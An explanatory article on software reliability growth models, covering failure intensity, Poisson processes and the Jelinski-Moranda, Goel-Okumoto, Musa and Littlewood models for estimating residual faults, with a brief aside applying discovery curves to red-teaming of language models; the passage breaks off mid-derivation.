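# Software reliability growth models and the estimation of undiscovered flaws

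## Faults, failures and the curve of discoveries over time

A software reliability growth model is a probability model of how a program's failures become rarer as people find and repair its defects. Engineers fit the model to the times when defects turned up and extend the fitted curve forward to estimate how many defects remain or predict how often the program will fail. The methods date from around 1970. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (Cusick, 2019) lists AT&T, IBM, Microsoft and NASA's Space Shuttle programme among the organisations that have used them.

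Suppose a team has tested a new payroll program for ten weeks and found 100 defects, 20 of them in the first week and only 3 in the last. The slowdown suggests that few are left, but the team's manager would like to know whether that means five or fifty. She would also like to know whether the program is fit to release, which she can't tell from a count of defects.

A *fault* is a defect in the code or design that can cause a failure ("bug" and "defect" mean the same here). A *failure* is an observed departure of a running system from what it should do. If payroll code gives every February 28 days, the fault exists from the day somebody typed it, but the failure comes on 29 February 2028, when an hourly worker's payslip leaves out a day. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) describe a fault as whatever in the program's instructions has to be changed to stop a failure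 from recurring. One fault can cause thousands of failures, or none if nobody supplies the input that triggers it. The *fault population* is the set of faults present in a system, found or not, and the *residual faults* are those still present when testing stops. *Flaw* is a broader term that also covers security vulnerabilities and the weaknesses of language models.

*Failure intensity* is the expected number of failures per unit of time at a given moment. A payroll program that currently fails about once every 50 hours of running has a failure intensity of 0.02 per hour. It depends on how people use the program, so engineers write down an *operational profile*, the relative frequencies with which different inputs occur in real use. For payroll it might be 90 percent ordinary pay runs, 9 percent changes of address or bank details and 1 percent year-end tax statements. A fault in the code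 for tax statements would then have most of its chances to cause a failure in the last month of the year.

The *discovery curve* plots the cumulative number of distinct flaws found against testing effort or time. *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) gives a small, typical data set of 24 failures in 72 hours. Sixteen came in the first 32 hours, five in the next 16 and three in the final 24. The first failure took half an hour to appear; the last came 10.7 hours after the one before it. If each failure exposed a new fault, the curve climbs steeply and then starts to flatten. Someone extending it by eye might guess a final total of 26 or 30. A reliability growth model instead extends it by calculation from stated assumptions.

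### Calendar time, test counts and execution time

The shape of a discovery curve depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Calendar time is the easiest to record, but it can easily mislead. If half the testers go on holiday in week eight, discoveries drop and the curve flattens, even though the program has not improved.

Counting tests avoids that trouble. John Musa, a Bell Laboratories engineer who shaped much of the field's practice, taught engineers to count in whatever units suit the product. His *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* gives runs, telephone calls, queries and transactions as examples. But Lyu points out that runs can differ widely in length, so a plain count gives a one-second test the same weight as one that lasts all night.

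Execution time, the processor time a program has spent running, is the closest measure of how heavily the program has been used. Musa and Ackerman observe that software that never runs never fails. In their worked example, testers recorded 98 failures over 73 days, but the program ran for only 11.03 hours of processor time. The second and third failures were a week apart on the calendar but less than two minutes apart in execution time. The last two both occurred on day 73, with half an hour of execution between them. Failures seem to crowd together on the calendar as testing goes on, but the execution time between them grows from seconds to half an hour, as expected when the software is improving.

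According to Lyu, modellers worked exclusively in calendar time until 1975, and the form of curve that fitted best varied from project to project. Using execution time removed much of this confusion and improved the predictions. However, execution-time figures depend on the speed of the processor, and a manager who needs a release date must convert them back into days. Often, nobody has recorded execution time at all. Someone who knows only the dates on which outsiders reported flaws in a product cannot tell from a flattening curve whether the flaws are running out or people have lost interest in looking for them.

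### Random events and changing rates

A program given the same inputs in the same state will produce the same result every time, so software does not fail by chance in the way that a worn bearing does. A panel of the US National Academies explained in a review of reliability growth in defence projects that the randomness comes from use, because nobody can predict when the next unusual request will reach the code that mishandles it.

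The usual mathematical description of such events is the *Poisson process*. Events arrive one at a time at some average rate, and the number in one period has no bearing on the number in the next. Musa and Ackerman compare software failures with calls reaching a switchboard and taxis breaking down in a city. If the average for a period is m, the probability of seeing exactly k events in it is

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

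where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). Take a program that nobody is repairing and that fails four times a week on average. The formula gives two failures or fewer in roughly one week out of four, and seven or more in about one week out of nine. A single quiet week is therefore very weak evidence that anything has improved.

A constant failure rate suits software that doesn't change, such as code permanently installed in a device. During testing, people keep repairing the program, so the rate should fall. A *non-homogeneous Poisson process* (NHPP) allows the expected rate to change with time, as the rate of calls to a switchboard does between mid-morning and midnight. Events are still random and independent over separate intervals, and the expected number in any interval is the area under the rate curve. Suppose a team expects 40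 failures in the first month, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. The actual counts will scatter around those values (when 10 are expected, the count will be between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time). If the halving continued indefinitely, which the data can't guarantee, the team would expect ten more failures after the first 70, for a total of 80.

Independence between failures is also an assumption. Lyu defends it by citing Musa's study of failure data from 15 projects, which found no significant correlation, but Lyu also mentions failures that tend to cluster. A common remedy is to count only the first failure from each fault.

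### How many faults remain, and how often they cause failures

The payroll manager asked for a count of faults, but her decision about release depends mostly on the rate of failures. Each fault causes failures at its own rate, which depends on how many inputs trigger it and how often users supply them. According to Lyu, the failure intensity of the whole program is the sum of the rates of all the faults still in it. A program can therefore have a high failure intensity because it contains many faults or because one fault causes failures often.

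Here are two invented programs.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults remaining | 200 | 1 |
| Rate of each fault | one failure in 1,000,000 hours | one failure in 100 hours |
| Rate of the whole program | one failure in 5,000 hours | one failure in 100 hours |
| Chance that 1,000 hours of testing shows no failure | about 82% | less than 0.01% |

Program A has 200 times as many faults as Program B but fails one-fiftieth as often, so a user would much rather have A. The bottom row matters just as much to anyone estimating a fault population. A thousand hours of testing under realistic use will almost certainly expose B's one fault, and repairing it leaves B with no faults. The same testing will most likely produce no failures in A, leaving the testers with no evidence of its 200 faults. Testing of this kind is good at finding the faults that dominate the failure rate but poor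 at counting the rare ones, because rare faults hardly affect the data.

Musa and Ackerman estimate both quantities for the program with 98 recorded failures. Their fitted curve levels off at about 105, so about seven failures were still to come, with 95 percent limits of 3 and 17. Failure intensity had dropped from about 13 per processor hour to about 0.85, with limits of 0.47 and 1.47. Both estimates are a little under 7 percent of their starting values. They match because, in the model Musa and Ackerman chose, every fault is equally likely to cause a failure, so the number of remaining faults and the failure intensity fall in proportion. In a program whose common faults surface first, the share of faults remaining would be larger than the share of the initial failure intensity remaining.

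The failure rate can also change while the number of faults stays the same. In an example from the National Academies panel, a system that engineers test in the cold, repair, and then test in the heat may fail more often than before, although it now has fewer ways of failing. Testers are also unusual users. Musa and Ackerman describe work at Hewlett-Packard on the built-in software of two computer terminals, where engineers deliberately tried to provoke failures. For the first terminal, the failure rate at the end of testing was 47,805 times the rate that customers later experienced. Part of that difference may reflect the company's method of estimating customers' failures from installed software revisions. Still, when the engineers applied the same factor to the second terminal, they predicted failures in 1.41 percent of units a year, and the observed figure was 1.58 percent. A failure rate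 measured in testing can therefore be used to predict the rate in ordinary use, but only after someone has measured the conversion factor on a similar product.

The National Academies panel distinguishes fault-proneness, the probability that software contains faults, from failure-proneness, the probability that it will fail in operation. Developers can measure fault-proneness before release, for instance as faults per thousand lines of code, but they cannot directly measure failure-proneness until the software is in use.

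The number of faults still matters. Program A is better for people who use it normally, but an attacker may search for exactly the input that ordinary users would supply once in a million hours, so each of the 200 faults gives the attacker another chance.

### From aircraft parts to software

Engineers plotted such curves for hardware before anyone did so for software. Northrop Aircraft had a model in 1956 for systems whose reliability improved through design changes. Duane (1964), in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, compared several complex mechanical and electromechanical systems under development and found that they improved at remarkably similar rates. Cumulative failures plotted against cumulative test time fell close to a straight line on log-log axes. According to the National Academies panel, gains come early in such programmes because the most common failure modes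 are likely to show up first, and fixing them helps most.

Cusick traces the first software model to an internal memorandum by G. R. Hudson in 1967. In 1971 Zygmund Jelinski and Paul Moranda were building one for the US Navy's tactical data system, against some resistance. Norman Schneidewind, who worked on the same problem at the time, told Cusick in an interview that contractors said their software did not fail, and that some engineers thought software reliability a contradiction because code does not wear out. In Jelinski and Moranda's model, published in *Software reliability Research* (1972), a program starts with a fixed but unknown number of faults. Martin Shooman independently published a model at about the same time.

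*A theory of software reliability and its application* (Musa, 1975) modelled reliability in terms of execution time and then converted the results into calendar dates, so that a project could revise its forecast after every failure. Musa told Cusick that, as far as he knew, he was the first to use such a model to manage an ongoing industrial project; before that, teams had basically guessed when their software would be ready. *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures* (Goel and Okumoto, 1979) then described software failures as an NHPP, which became the most common framework for later work. By the 1990s there were more than a hundred models. Musa complained that researchers kept adjusting proven models for small gains.

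### Language models and red-teaming

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of what came before. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings that no programmer wrote. Developers first adjust these settings by training the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it follows instructions and declines harmful requests. When a model misbehaves, there is usually no faulty line of code to correct, so developers often train it further, which can alter many behaviours at once. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its flaws before others use them. People, or other programs, send the model inputs designed to make it break its developers' rules, and record the attempts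 that succeed. An analyst can draw a discovery curve from that record after deciding which successes are instances of the same flaw, though researchers disagree on how to decide this. The horizontal axis may be days, attempts or hours of work. Like the engineers at Hewlett-Packard, red-teamers choose their inputs to cause failures, so the share of their attempts that succeed is not the rate at which the model fails in ordinary use.

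## Models that assume a fixed number of equally findable faults

The simplest way to turn a discovery curve into a forecast is to assume that a program starts with a certain number of faults, all equally easy to find. Jelinski and Moranda's 1972 model makes this assumption. The Goel-Okumoto and Musa models share it, and differ mainly in how they treat chance and time.

### Jelinski and Moranda's staircase

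Call the starting number of faults N. Suppose that each fault, for as long as it stays in the program, causes failures at the same constant rate φ (the Greek letter phi). With all N faults present, the program fails at the rate Nφ. The first failure exposes one fault, a programmer removes it, and the rate drops to φ(N − 1). By the time testers are waiting for the i-th failure, i − 1 faults have gone, so the rate is

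φ(N − i + 1)

Plotted against time, the failure rate falls in equal steps and reaches zero when the last fault is removed. The average wait for the i-th failure is 1 divided by the rate just before it. If a program has ten faults and φ is 0.01 per hour, testers wait an average of 10 hours for the first failure and 100 hours between the ninth and the tenth. Finding all ten faults takes 293 hours on average, and the last fault accounts for about a third of that.

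Farr (1983), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, written for the US Navy, sets out the assumptions. In plain words they are:

- The program starts with a fixed number of faults, and nobody adds new code during testing.
- Every fault is equally likely to cause a failure, and the faults act independently.
- The failure rate stays constant from one failure to the next.
- Programmers repair each fault the moment it causes a failure, and never introduce another.
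- Testers use the program much as its eventual users will.

Farr adds that the model treats all faults as equally severe, and suggests fitting separate models to critical, lesser and trivial ones. He also doubts the assumption that repairs are always perfect. Slow repair is less of a problem if testers count only the first failure from each fault.

### Estimating N from the gaps between failures

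Testers know neither N nor φ. They know the gaps between failures, x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. *Maximum likelihood* is the usual method of estimation: choose the values of N and φ that would have made the observed gaps most probable. When failures come at a constant rate r, the probability density of a gap of length x is re^(−rx). The gaps are independent, so the likelihood of the whole record is the product of n such terms:

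L(N, φ) = ∏ φ(N − i + 1) e^(−φ(N − i + 1)xᵢ), for i = 1 to n

For any value of N, the likelihood is highest when φ equals n divided by the sum of all the (N − i + 1)xᵢ. That sum is the program's total exposure in fault-hours (an hour of running with 40 faults present counts as 40), so φ is the number of failures per fault-hour. A computer can then try successive values of N and keep the one with the highest likelihood.

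Sometimes there isn't one, because the likelihood goes on rising however large N becomes. Farr reproduces a test for this, due to Littlewood and Verrall. A finite best estimate exists only if

Σ(i − 1)xᵢ / Σ(i − 1) > Σxᵢ / n

The right-hand side is the plain average of the gaps. The left-hand side is a weighted average that gives the second gap a weight of 1, the third a weight of 2, and so on. It exceeds the plain average only if the gaps tend to get longer. Equivalently, if testing stops at the n-th failure, the inequality holds only if the earlier failures came, on average, in the first half of the testing period. Otherwise the best fit is an infinite number of faults, each with a vanishingly small rate, and a constant total failure rate that repairs do not lower.

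Suppose a program fails three times in twelve hours. If the gaps are 2, 4 and 6 hours, the best whole-number estimate of N is 3, which means that no faults are left. Gaps of 3, 4 and 5 hours give an estimate of 5, and three gaps of 4 hours give an infinite estimate. Three failures are too few for a practical estimate, but the same sensitivity persists with much larger samples.

### Goel and Okumoto's curve

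Goel and Okumoto started from the discovery curve itself. Let m(t) be the expected number of faults found by time t, a the expected number that testers would find if they went on for ever, and b the rate at which each remaining fault comes to light. New finds arrive in proportion to the faults that remain:

m′(t) = b(a − m(t)), with m(0) = 0

The solution is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

This curve rises steeply at first and levels off at a. Its slope, abe^(−bt), is the failure intensity. After testing for a time T, the expected number of remaining faults is ae^(−bT), and the failure intensity is b times that number.

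For the payroll program's ten weeks of testing, a curve with a = 114 and b = 0.21 per week gives a total of 100 faults found, with 22 in the first week (the team found 20) and 3 in the last. The manager would then expect about 14 faults to remain and the program to fail about three times a week at the current rate of testing. The chance of no failures in the next week would be about 7 percent.

Okumoto and Goel also used the curve to decide when to stop testing. Each extra week of testing costs money, but each fault that testers catch avoids a more expensive repair after release. Farr shows that the total cost is lowest if testing stops when the weekly rate of finds, abe^(−bT), has fallen to the cost of a week's testing divided by the saving per fault. If the payroll company pays 5,000 dollars for a week of testing and saves the same amount on every fault caught before release, it should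 stop when finds fall to one a week. On this curve, that happens after about 15 weeks, with about five faults still in the program.

The model is still in everyday use. *Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction* (Pritchard, Mitra and Nagaraju, 2024) used it as one of the baselines for a new forecasting method, and it outperformed the new method on one of the paper's two data sets.

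### A fixed number or a random one

In the Jelinski-Moranda model, the initial number of faults, N, is unknown but fixed. In the Goel-Okumoto model, that number is random and follows a Poisson distribution with mean a. If a is 100, two teams working from the same specification might write programs with 92 and 107 faults.

Miller showed in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth* (1985) how closely the two models are related. In Jelinski and Moranda's model, each of the N faults has its own random waiting time, and sorting these times gives the order of discovery. Each fault has been found by time t with probability 1 − e^(−φt), so the expected number found is N(1 − e^(−φt)), the same curve as in Goel and Okumoto's model. Drawing N from a Poisson distribution turns Jelinski and Moranda's model into Goel and Okumoto's.

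The models differ in what they imply after a month in which unusually many faults are found. If N is fixed and known, extra finds leave fewer faults behind. In Goel and Okumoto's model, the expected number of faults remaining after time T is ae^(−bT) however many have been found, because extra finds remove faults but are also evidence that the program had more to begin with, and the two effects cancel exactly.

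A single test record can't show which model is right, because a program has only one initial number of faults, and that number looks the same whether it was fixed or drawn at random. Debugging fresh copies of the program doesn't help, because every copy starts with the same faults. An experimenter would need many programs written independently to the same specification. Miller describes an experiment by Nagel that had 50 debugging runs for each program but only two programs for each specification.

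Treating the starting number of faults as random also limits how much can be learned from longer testing. *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* (2001) proves that the estimates of a and b are not *consistent*, meaning that they do not close in on the true values as the testing period grows without limit. If a is 100 but a particular program started with 85 faults, endless testing will reveal only those 85, and the estimate of a will settle at 85. This matters little to a manager who wants to know about her own program. But the estimate of b is also limited, because it can never be based on more than 85 discovery times.

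### Musa's model and the conversion to calendar time

In Musa's basic model, as in Jelinski and Moranda's, the failure rate falls in equal steps, but time is measured as execution time. Musa also split φ into two factors that engineers can study separately. One is the number of times per second that the processor could run through the program's instructions from beginning to end. The other is the fault exposure ratio, which *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (Pai, 2002) describes as the average number of failures per remaining fault in one such pass.

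This gives a project an estimate before its first failure. According to Farr, Musa drew on earlier studies that had found between 3.36 and 7.98 errors per thousand instructions, with a weighted mean of 5.43. At that mean, a team would estimate about 109 faults in a new program of 20,000 instructions, then revise the estimate as failures occurred. Musa also allowed for repairs that remove slightly less than one fault per failure (0.94 to 1.00 in the programs he examined) and for tests that strain a program harder than its users do. Farr shows that the model reduces to Jelinski and Moranda's when exactly one fault is removed per failure.

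If M is the number of failures needed to expose every fault and T₀ is the average time between failures at the start, then after an execution time τ (tau) the average time between failures is

T₀ e^(τ/(MT₀))

assuming that testing is no harsher than ordinary use. Take M = 100 and T₀ = 1 hour. Every doubling of the time between failures then costs the same 69 hours of processor time. To go from one hour between failures to two, the team has to find and repair 50 faults. To go from ten hours to twenty, it has to repair only five.

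Musa's conversion to calendar time depends on that difference. Testing uses three resources: people who run tests and recognise failures, people who make repairs, and computer time. Each hour of execution and each failure requires a certain amount of each resource, and whichever is scarcest at a given moment limits the pace of testing. Suppose the team has one programmer, who needs a full day for each repair, and a computer that is available for ten hours a day. The first doubling takes 50 working days, because the computer is often idle while the programmer makes repairs. The doubling from ten hours to twenty takes about seven days, because the limit is now computer time. Farr describes this as the usual order, often with a middle period in which the people running the tests are the bottleneck. The conversion requires many inputs, including staffing levels and the longest queue of unrepaired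 faults that a programmer will tolerate.

### How much depends on a slight bend

When the fitted curve is Goel and Okumoto's, maximum likelihood uses only two facts from the record: the number of faults found, n, and the average time at which testers found them. The estimate of b is the value that satisfies

(average discovery time)/T = 1/(bT) − 1/(e^(bT) − 1)

and the estimated total is n/(1 − e^(−bT)). The table applies these formulas to a project that has found 100 faults by time T. The second column shows how many of the 100 the fitted curve places in the first half of testing. The last column is the failure intensity at the end, expressed as the number of failures that would occur in another period of length T if that rate persisted.

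| Average discovery time | Finds in the first half | Estimated total | Estimated residual faults | Final failure intensity, per period T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40T | 64.9 | 141 | 41 | 51 |
| 0.45T | 57.5 | 221 | 121 | 73 |
| 0.49T | 51.5 | 884 | 784 | 94 |
| 0.50T | 50 | no finite value | no finite value | 100 |

If testing lasted 100 days, moving the average day of discovery from day 45 to day 49 adds 663 faults to the estimate, and moving it to day 50 makes the estimate infinite. The curves for the last two rows would both look like straight lines on a plot.

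Chance alone can easily move the average that far, since its standard deviation with 100 discoveries is nearly three days. If the true total were 221 and every assumption of the model held, the estimate would still fall below 162 or above 441 in about a third of such projects, and it would be infinite in about one in 25. The estimate also depends on the choice of model. Jelinski and Moranda's likelihood, applied to the same discovery times, gives totals of about 137, 205 and 600 for the first three rows. In the third row, the two models' totals differ by nearly 300 faults, even though the models cannot be distinguished from a single record.

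The failure intensity in the last column is much steadier, only doubling while the estimate of residual faults goes from 41 to infinity. The data were collected while the program was failing, so they provide direct evidence of how often it fails. Estimating the total number of faults requires extending the curve to where it levels off, and that point is hard to locate when the curve has hardly begun to bend.

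### A Bayesian repair

In *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, Littlewood and Sofer found the same instability in estimates from failure records published by Musa. For one program, the estimates of N after the 9th to the 14th failures were 12, 19, 55, infinity, 22 and 15. For another, the estimate stayed infinite for the first 150 failures.

Later in testing they met the opposite error, which they thought more serious. From the 25th failure of the first program onwards, the estimate of N equalled the number of faults already found. After every repair, the model therefore implied that the program was perfect, but the program failed 13 more times. Farr describes a precaution proposed by Forman and Singpurwalla, who would trust an estimate close to n only if the likelihood had the bell shape around its peak that statistical theory predicts for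 large samples, and would otherwise wait for another failure. Littlewood and Sofer doubted that this helped much, because Forman and Singpurwalla had found that the estimates can be trusted only when debugging is nearly complete, and nobody knows when that is.

Littlewood and Sofer began their own remedy by estimating λ and φ instead of N and φ, where λ = Nφ is the initial failure rate. The model's failure rate, plotted against the number of repairs, is a straight line that falls from λ to zero at N repairs. All the data lie towards the left of the line, so they determine λ quite well, but a small error in the slope greatly changes the estimate of N.

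They also replaced the single best estimate with a Bayesian calculation. A Bayesian analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what she believes about the unknown quantities before seeing the data. Multiplying it by the likelihood gives the *posterior*, which expresses what she should believe afterwards. Littlewood and Sofer used flat priors, which treat all positive values of λ and φ as equally plausible. Predictions then average over every combination of λ and φ that is compatible with the data, and the analyst can calculate the probability that no faults remain. (One odd consequence is that there is no finite average time to the next failure, because the next failure may never come.)

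The modified model predicted better than the original on every data set Littlewood and Sofer analysed. For the program where maximum likelihood had repeatedly given an estimate of zero remaining faults, it put the probability of perfection between 20 and 62 percent, which was still high because the program was about to fail each time. It did much worse on another of Musa's systems. After the 80th failure, it gave a 94 percent probability that no faults were left, and at least 21 more failures followed. Littlewood and Sofer had reservations about that data set, because the program seemed to improve abruptly halfway through.

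Even the modified model's predictions were usually too optimistic. Littlewood and Sofer blamed the assumption that all faults are equally findable. If the early repairs remove the faults that cause failures most often, the true failure rate drops steeply and then flattens out, and a straight line fitted to it will end up too low. The estimates of λ, the program's initial failure rate, support this explanation. Further testing can't change the initial rate, but in the first program's record its maximum-likelihood estimate fell from about 0.0077 failures per second after 15 failures to 0.0026 after 37.

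## Models in which faults differ or never run out

Littlewood and Sofer blamed their over-optimistic predictions on the assumption that all faults are equally findable. Miller drops it and gives each fault its own rate. If fault i causes failures at the rate λᵢ (lambda), it has come to light by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λᵢt). The expected number of faults found by time t is the sum over all the faults:

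M(t) = Σ(1 − e^(−λᵢt))

The slope of this curve is the failure intensity, Σλᵢe^(−λᵢt). The same mathematics applies to repeated attempts to make a language model misbehave, with t measured in attempts instead of hours.

Suppose a program has ten faults that each cause a failure once in 10 hours on average, and ninety that each do so once in 1,000 hours. At the start it fails 1.09 times an hour. After 50 hours of testing and repair, almost all of the ten common faults and about four of the rare ones are gone, and the program fails 0.09 times an hour. The failure intensity has fallen by 92 percent, but 86 percent of the faults remain. From then on the failure intensity hardly changes for hundreds of hours. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, describes a similar pattern in most reliability growth data, with a brief period of frequent failures followed by a long period of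 failures at a low, constant rate.

Miller keeps the other usual assumptions: steady random use, immediate and perfect repair, and faults that act independently. He knew of exceptions to independence. At a NASA laboratory, G. E. Migneault had seen a program with two faults fail more often than their separate rates would imply.

### From equal rates to an endless supply

Nobody can list the rates of faults that nobody has found, so modellers describe them by a probability distribution. Bev Littlewood's 1981 model draws them from a *gamma distribution*, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. In this distribution, the number of faults with a rate near λ is proportional to

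λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ)

where α (alpha) controls the shape and β (beta) the scale. The average rate is α/β. Testing tends to remove the faults with high rates first, and after a time t the average rate of those that remain has dropped to α/(β + t). Late repairs therefore improve the program less than early ones, as Littlewood and Sofer suspected.

Miller showed that several well-known models are special or limiting cases of this formula.

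| Model | Rates of the faults | Expected finds by time t | Total if testing never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinski-Moranda, Goel-Okumoto | all equal to φ (α and β grow without limit while α/β stays at φ) | N(1 − e^(−φt)) | finite, N |
| Littlewood | gamma, with α above 0 | N(1 − (1 + t/β)^(−α)) | finite, N |
| Musa-Okumoto | α = 0 | γ ln(1 + t/β) | infinite |
| Power law | α between −1 and 0, β = 0 | ct^k, where k = −α | infinite |

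(In the Goel-Okumoto model, N is the expected number of faults. The constants γ and c set the height of the curve.)

As α falls towards zero, the distribution includes more and more faults with tiny rates. In the logarithmic model that Musa and Okumoto published in 1984, α is zero and the number of faults is unlimited. Well below a rate of 1/β, every tenfold range of rates contains the same expected number of faults, about 2.3γ. For example, as many faults appear once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours as once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. With γ = 20 and β = 10 hours, testers would expect to find 92 faults in the first 990 hours, 46 more by 9,990 hours and another 46 by 99,990 hours. The failure intensity, γ/(β + t), starts at 2 per hour and drops to 0.02, 0.002 and 0.0002 at those three times. In this model, a program can therefore become as reliable as anyone likes while still containing an unlimited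 number of faults.

The power law produces Duane's straight lines on log-log axes. If k is 0.5, doubling the number of finds takes four times as much testing, and each tenfold range of rates contains about three times as many faults as the range above it. The formula makes the failure intensity infinite at the start. Miller's more general version avoids this by letting β be greater than zero, which he interprets as debugging done before timing began.

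Two other kinds of model fall outside this family. Littlewood and Verrall's, from 1973, describes the gaps between failures directly. The program's failure rate before the i-th failure is a random draw from a gamma distribution whose scale, ψ(i), increases with i, so later rates tend to be lower. The chance that the i-th gap lasts longer than t is

(1 + t/ψ(i))^(−α)

ψ(i) is usually a constant plus a multiple of i or i². A new draw can be higher than the last, so the model allows for repairs that make a program worse. The rate never reaches zero, and the total number of failures is unlimited.

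In S-shaped models, discoveries come slowly at first, speed up and then level off. A common formula is

m(t) = a(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt))

where a is the finite total and testers find faults fastest at time 1/b. Under Miller's assumptions this shape is impossible, because each fault's expected contribution to the failure intensity, λe^(−λt), falls from the first moment, so the sum must fall too. When a real curve is S-shaped, something other than the removal of faults is affecting it. More testers may have joined, for example, or the existing ones may have learned where to look.

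### How widely the rates vary

Measurements of the rates of many faults in real use would make it easier to choose among these models. E. N. Adams of IBM came closest to providing them, in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984). He had records of both how much customers had used the software and the defects they encountered. He sorted the defects in nine products into eight classes by estimated rate, from those that would cause a problem about once in 19 months of use to those that would cause one once in 5,000 years. In every product, about a third of the defects were in the 5,000-year class, and no more than about 2.5 percent were in the two most troublesome classes, whose defects would each cause a problem at least once every five years.

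In the first of the nine products, the two classes of defects that cause failures most often contained 1.9 percent of the defects but would produce roughly two-thirds of the failures, while the two that cause failures least often contained 63 percent of the defects and would produce about 2 percent. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, likewise state the general result that a small proportion of latent faults causes most failures in operation. Because some corrections introduce new errors, Adams considered whether customers should install every correction in advance. He concluded that most of the benefit came from correcting a few common defects found early. Once a product had seen some hundreds of months of use, a typical customer would do better to correct most defects only after they caused trouble.

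The evidence is limited, however. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, Jones (2020) calls Adams's data set tiny, but one of the few public ones that include usage. IBM recorded usage because it charged customers by machine use.

Researchers have also disagreed about the pattern of the rates. Miller reports that R. W. Phillips, also at IBM, found that the number of faults at each rate was proportional to an inverse power of that rate, which leads to the power law and an infinite total. Nagel's repeated debugging experiments for NASA suggested a roughly geometric pattern, in which each fault's rate is a fixed fraction of the one before. This also gives an infinite total, and a curve close to Musa and Okumoto's. Adams's IBM records had supported the power law, but Robert Mullen later found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve,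 fitted them better. A log-normal model has a finite number of faults.

*Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) sets out and tests a plausible reason to expect failure rates to follow a log-normal pattern. A program reaches a given piece of code through a series of branches, and the chance of reaching it is the product of the chances at each branch. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. In a program of more than 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency, the rates at which different blocks of code ran were roughly log-normal, although the fit was poor in the tails. The blocks containing 28 known faults did not differ significantly from the rest in how often they ran.

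Bishop and Bloomfield also quote Mullen's estimates of the spread for five IBM products. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the rate, σ (sigma), ranged from 2.56 to 3.51. At these values, if a product's faults were ranked by rate, the fault a tenth of the way from the top would cause between 700 and 8,000 times as many failures as the fault a tenth of the way from the bottom.

### Similar curves with different totals

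Suppose testers find 60 faults in the first half of a test of length T and 40 in the second half. All the main models can reproduce those two numbers exactly. The table shows what each model then implies, taking α = 1 for Littlewood's model.

| Model | Finds by T/4 | Finds by 3T/4 | Expected total | Finds in a further period T | Final failure intensity, per period T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto | 33 | 82 | 180 | 44 | 65 |
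| Littlewood | 33 | 82 | 300 | 50 | 67 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 34 | 82 | infinite | 54 | 68 |
| Power law | 36 | 81 | infinite | 67 | 74 |

The four curves never differ by more than five finds during the test, which is well within the scatter expected in a real record. Their final failure intensities differ by about 14 percent. The forecasts for a second period of the same length differ by about half, and the estimates of faults remaining range from 80 to infinity, so the estimate an analyst reports depends mostly on the choice of model.

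### Faults too rare to affect the curve

A better fitting method cannot solve this problem. Adding 1,000 faults to any program, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing during the whole test, raises the expected number of finds by 1,000 × 0.00001, or 0.01, and the expected number of residual faults by 999.99. In 99 tests out of 100, none of the added faults will appear, and the testers' record will be the same as it would have been without them, so no statistical method can detect the difference from the record.

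Miller proves a more general result about programs with infinitely many faults whose rates add up to a finite number. If a series of finite programs contains only the first ten of these faults, the first hundred, the first thousand and so on, the probabilities of their discovery times converge to those in the infinite program. He also proves a theorem about models that have a fixed number of faults with randomly drawn rates, such as Littlewood's. If the expected discovery curves of a series of such models approach a curve that rises without limit, the models approach an NHPP with that curve. Littlewood's model approaches Musa and Okumoto's in this way as α approaches zero. Miller adds that when α is small, Musa and Okumoto's infinite model may fit data from a finite Littlewood process better than Littlewood's own model does.

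For any model with an infinite total number of faults and any length of test, some model with a finite total gives almost the same probability to every possible record. Leaving out all the faults beyond some point in the list produces such a model. If the rates of the omitted faults add up to s, the chance that any of them would have appeared in a test of length T is less than sT, and a late enough cutoff makes sT as small as desired. Conversely, adding an endless list of faults whose rates sum to almost nothing makes a finite total infinite while barely changing the probabilities. A long record can still rule out a particular curve, and the theorems do not imply that real programs contain infinitely many faults or that every finite model resembles every infinite one.

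Ariela Sofer and Miller argued that no single family of curves could be justified, so they tried doing without a particular formula, in a paper reproduced in Miller's *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (1991). They required only that the failure intensity never rise, that its decline never speed up, and that its higher-order differences continue the same pattern of alternating signs. Their method finds the sequence of this kind that lies closest to the data, then works out the highest and lowest ways of continuing it. For example, if the fitted intensity is 5 finds a week in the second-to-last week and 4 in the last, the first two requirements alone allow a highest continuation that stays at 4 a week forever and a lowest that goes 3, 2, 1 and then zero, for six more finds in all. The total number of future finds could therefore be anything from six to infinity unless the analyst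 assumes more about the shape of the curve.

### Bishop and Bloomfield's limit on the failure rate

The failure rate is much easier to estimate than the number of faults, because the faults that testing misses tend to be those that rarely cause failures. The 1,000 added faults increase the expected failure intensity by only about 0.01 per period T. Miller's assumptions also imply a simple upper limit on the expected failure intensity, though not on the number of faults. Since the intensity can only fall, at the end of a test it cannot be higher than its average over the test. In the example of the four models, that average is 100 per period T, and the models' final values lie between 65 and 74.

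Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, derived a limit that uses no failure data at all. It works one fault at a time. A fault with rate λ survives a test of length t with probability e^(−λt). If it survives it goes on causing failures at the rate λ, and if it doesn't it causes none. Its expected contribution to the failure intensity after the test is therefore

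λe^(−λt)

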